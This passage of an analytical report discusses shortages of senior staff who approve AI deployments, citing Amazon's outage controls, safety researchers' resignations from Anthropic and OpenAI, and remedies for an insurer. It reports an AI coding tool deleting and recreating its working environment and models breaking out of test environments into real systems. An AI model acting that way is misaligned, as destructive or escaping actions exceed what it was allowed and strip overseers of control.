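Amazon did confirm a different control at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which now has "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Amazon introduced it after a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator in December 2025. Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* reproduces the Financial Times' account, in which engineers let an AI coding tool make changes and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon denied that AI was to blame. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. If any colleague does, the reviews require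 far fewer senior people than they would if every reviewer had to be an expert.

Requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change can take up much of their time. Suppose 20 junior engineers each produce five such changes a day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. The checks would take 25 hours a day, which is the full working time of about three senior engineers. If AI doubled the number of changes and the organisation added no senior engineers, they would have only about seven minutes for each check. An organisation should therefore limit senior approval to changes that could do serious harm.

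Briefly also repeats reports from several Amazon engineers that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon cut a further 16,000 jobs in January. The engineers' accounts are the closest this case comes to linking job cuts to lower reliability, but they are not measurements, and they do not separate the effect of losing senior staff from that of losing other staff.

### Departures from Anthropic and OpenAI

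Several people left the leading AI companies in 2026 and criticised how the companies handle risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, interprets the resignation as a sign that governments are putting pressure on companies' safety structures, though one resignation is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

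Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. In Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because their rivals would be less careful. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The resignation therefore did not leave a safety post empty.

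Two research leaders who stayed at Anthropic agreed with parts of the criticism. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Aligning superintelligence means making AI that is far more capable than people do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

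*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that neither company commented at first. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Both companies had paused some testing over the summer, after their models broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI, made public in early October, relates more directly to deployment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds that Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches and, after three and a half years, was among the company's longest-serving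 employees.

Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which grow as systems become more capable. Robinson proposed learning instead from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

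OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This is some evidence that people inside the company can still stop a release, though it is only one launch.

These departures are not enough to show that either company is short of qualified leaders. Showing that would require knowing how many people can approve or block a deployment, how many of them have left and whether the company replaced them. The complaints are mostly about pace and priorities, so they are better evidence that experts lacked influence than that there were too few of them.

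On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that staff have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

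The disagreement depends on whether an insider can change a launch decision. If so, each departure removes a check where it matters most. If not, leaving does little harm and could increase the supply of experts who can assess the companies from outside. The answer probably differs from post to post, since someone who can block a release gives up more influence by leaving than someone who only writes the report on it. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since the letter invites readers to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build safer AI.

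### Where future senior leaders will come from

Hochstein warns that an industry without junior recruits eventually runs out of senior staff. This warning is easy to ignore because the shortage takes years to appear.

Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers and loses five a year. If one junior recruit in four eventually reaches that level, the company needs to hire 20 juniors a year. If it hired only seven, it would gain fewer than two senior engineers a year to replace the five. If it takes ten years to become senior, nobody would notice the shortfall until the mid-2030s, when the company could not fix it quickly.

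There is some evidence that junior hiring is falling. Anthropic's figures, given in the previous section, show a sharp drop in juniors' share of technical hires, although in a growing company the share can fall faster than the number. In a wider study of US payroll records, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

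By contrast, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that they had found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both results can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the market. Higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom may also have hurt young software developers. Both studies are more than a year old, and AI has become much more capable since then.

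A second worry is that juniors who do get hired will learn less. Shilpi Handa, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says in Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* that junior lawyers and engineers who rely on AI may not develop the judgement to assess its work. This fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but it is an analyst's opinion, and the article does not identify the surveys behind it. AI could also help some juniors learn faster, for instance by explaining unfamiliar code whenever they ask.

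Ford's experience suggests that employers can change course. According to McManus' commentary in Lichtenberg, the carmaker installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and other automated systems to replace veteran engineers. Quality did not improve as hoped, so Ford rehired veterans to train the systems and mentor younger staff. It later returned to the top of an industry quality ranking, though other changes may have contributed. Ford could do this because its veterans were still available, but a company that had stopped training people 15 years earlier would have none to rehire.

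The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its model analyst could become the next senior technical leader, but only with practice at making the leader's decisions. The analyst could write a recommendation on each threshold before seeing the leader's, and the two could then discuss any difference. This takes about an hour each time and gives the leader a second opinion.

### Comparing the remedies

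| Remedy | How soon it helps | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower deployment | At once | Delays the benefits, and rivals may not wait | Established practice in air traffic control; OpenAI shelved a launch |
| Shared or outside experts | Weeks or months | They know the organisation less well and may come from the same small pool | Proposals and voluntary commitments, with few results so far |
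| Delegated stop powers | As soon as staff have practised | Covers stopping, not approval or restart | Incident timings show the value of acting early |
| Retention pay | Months | Does nothing about missing authority, and may only move people between employers | Indirect: UK government posts that low pay helped to leave unfilled |
| AI assistance | Weeks | The leader may approve a summary without checking it | Untested for senior approvals |

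**Slower deployment** is the only remedy that needs no additional people. The insurer could refuse to launch a fifth system until a second leader is in post. It could also give thresholds expiry dates, so that the affected claims would go to people whenever nobody had time to renew a threshold. This would make a shortage visible, much as flight cuts do. Delay has real drawbacks, and McManus argues that most companies outside the AI industry are already adopting AI too slowly. But approving a system without proper consideration saves time only until the first serious fault.

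**Outside experts** suit occasional, well-defined work such as checking a threshold test once a year, and several small insurers could share one. Handa proposes a commercial version, in which an independent firm checks AI decisions against what happened. The AI companies also promised external assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, in an accord at the White House on 29 September. Vellante (2026) notes in *The AI control gap* that the accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to impose penalties, so a company could receive a bad assessment and carry on. An insurer should therefore decide in advance what a bad report will trigger. An outside expert can advise on the remaining risk, but somebody at the insurer has to accept it.

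**Delegated stop powers** make the organisation less dependent on one person during a fault. The insurer has already given them to its shift supervisor, and should now delegate some restarts too. A deputy could restart the system after a short halt if the cause is known and the repair has passed a test the leader wrote in advance. If the leader and deputy are each away for 30% of working hours, and their absences are unrelated, both would be away 9% of the time. The insurer could reduce that further by not letting them take leave together.

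Retention pay makes sense when people are leaving for better offers. Coxon and Robinson objected to how their companies were run, and higher pay would not have addressed their objections. An employer should ask people why they are leaving before deciding what to offer them.

AI assistance can save a senior leader a lot of time. It could compare a supplier's test cases with the insurer's own claims, or list every change since the last approval. The danger is that it gradually takes over the approval decision as well. Suppose a system takes ten weeks to build and two to approve, so approval takes a sixth of the total time. If AI cuts the building to one week, approval takes two-thirds, and the leader becomes the obvious person to hurry. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to push AI companies to let agents make go/no-go decisions. They warn that a reviewer would find it harder to spot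 a flawed judgement at that level than a mistake in a narrow task.

The insurer can use AI to assemble the evidence and still have a person make the decision. The leader should record why they approved each system and what result would have made them refuse, then check a few of the underlying cases directly. If the leader doesn't have time for even this much, the insurer has more systems than it can safely approve.
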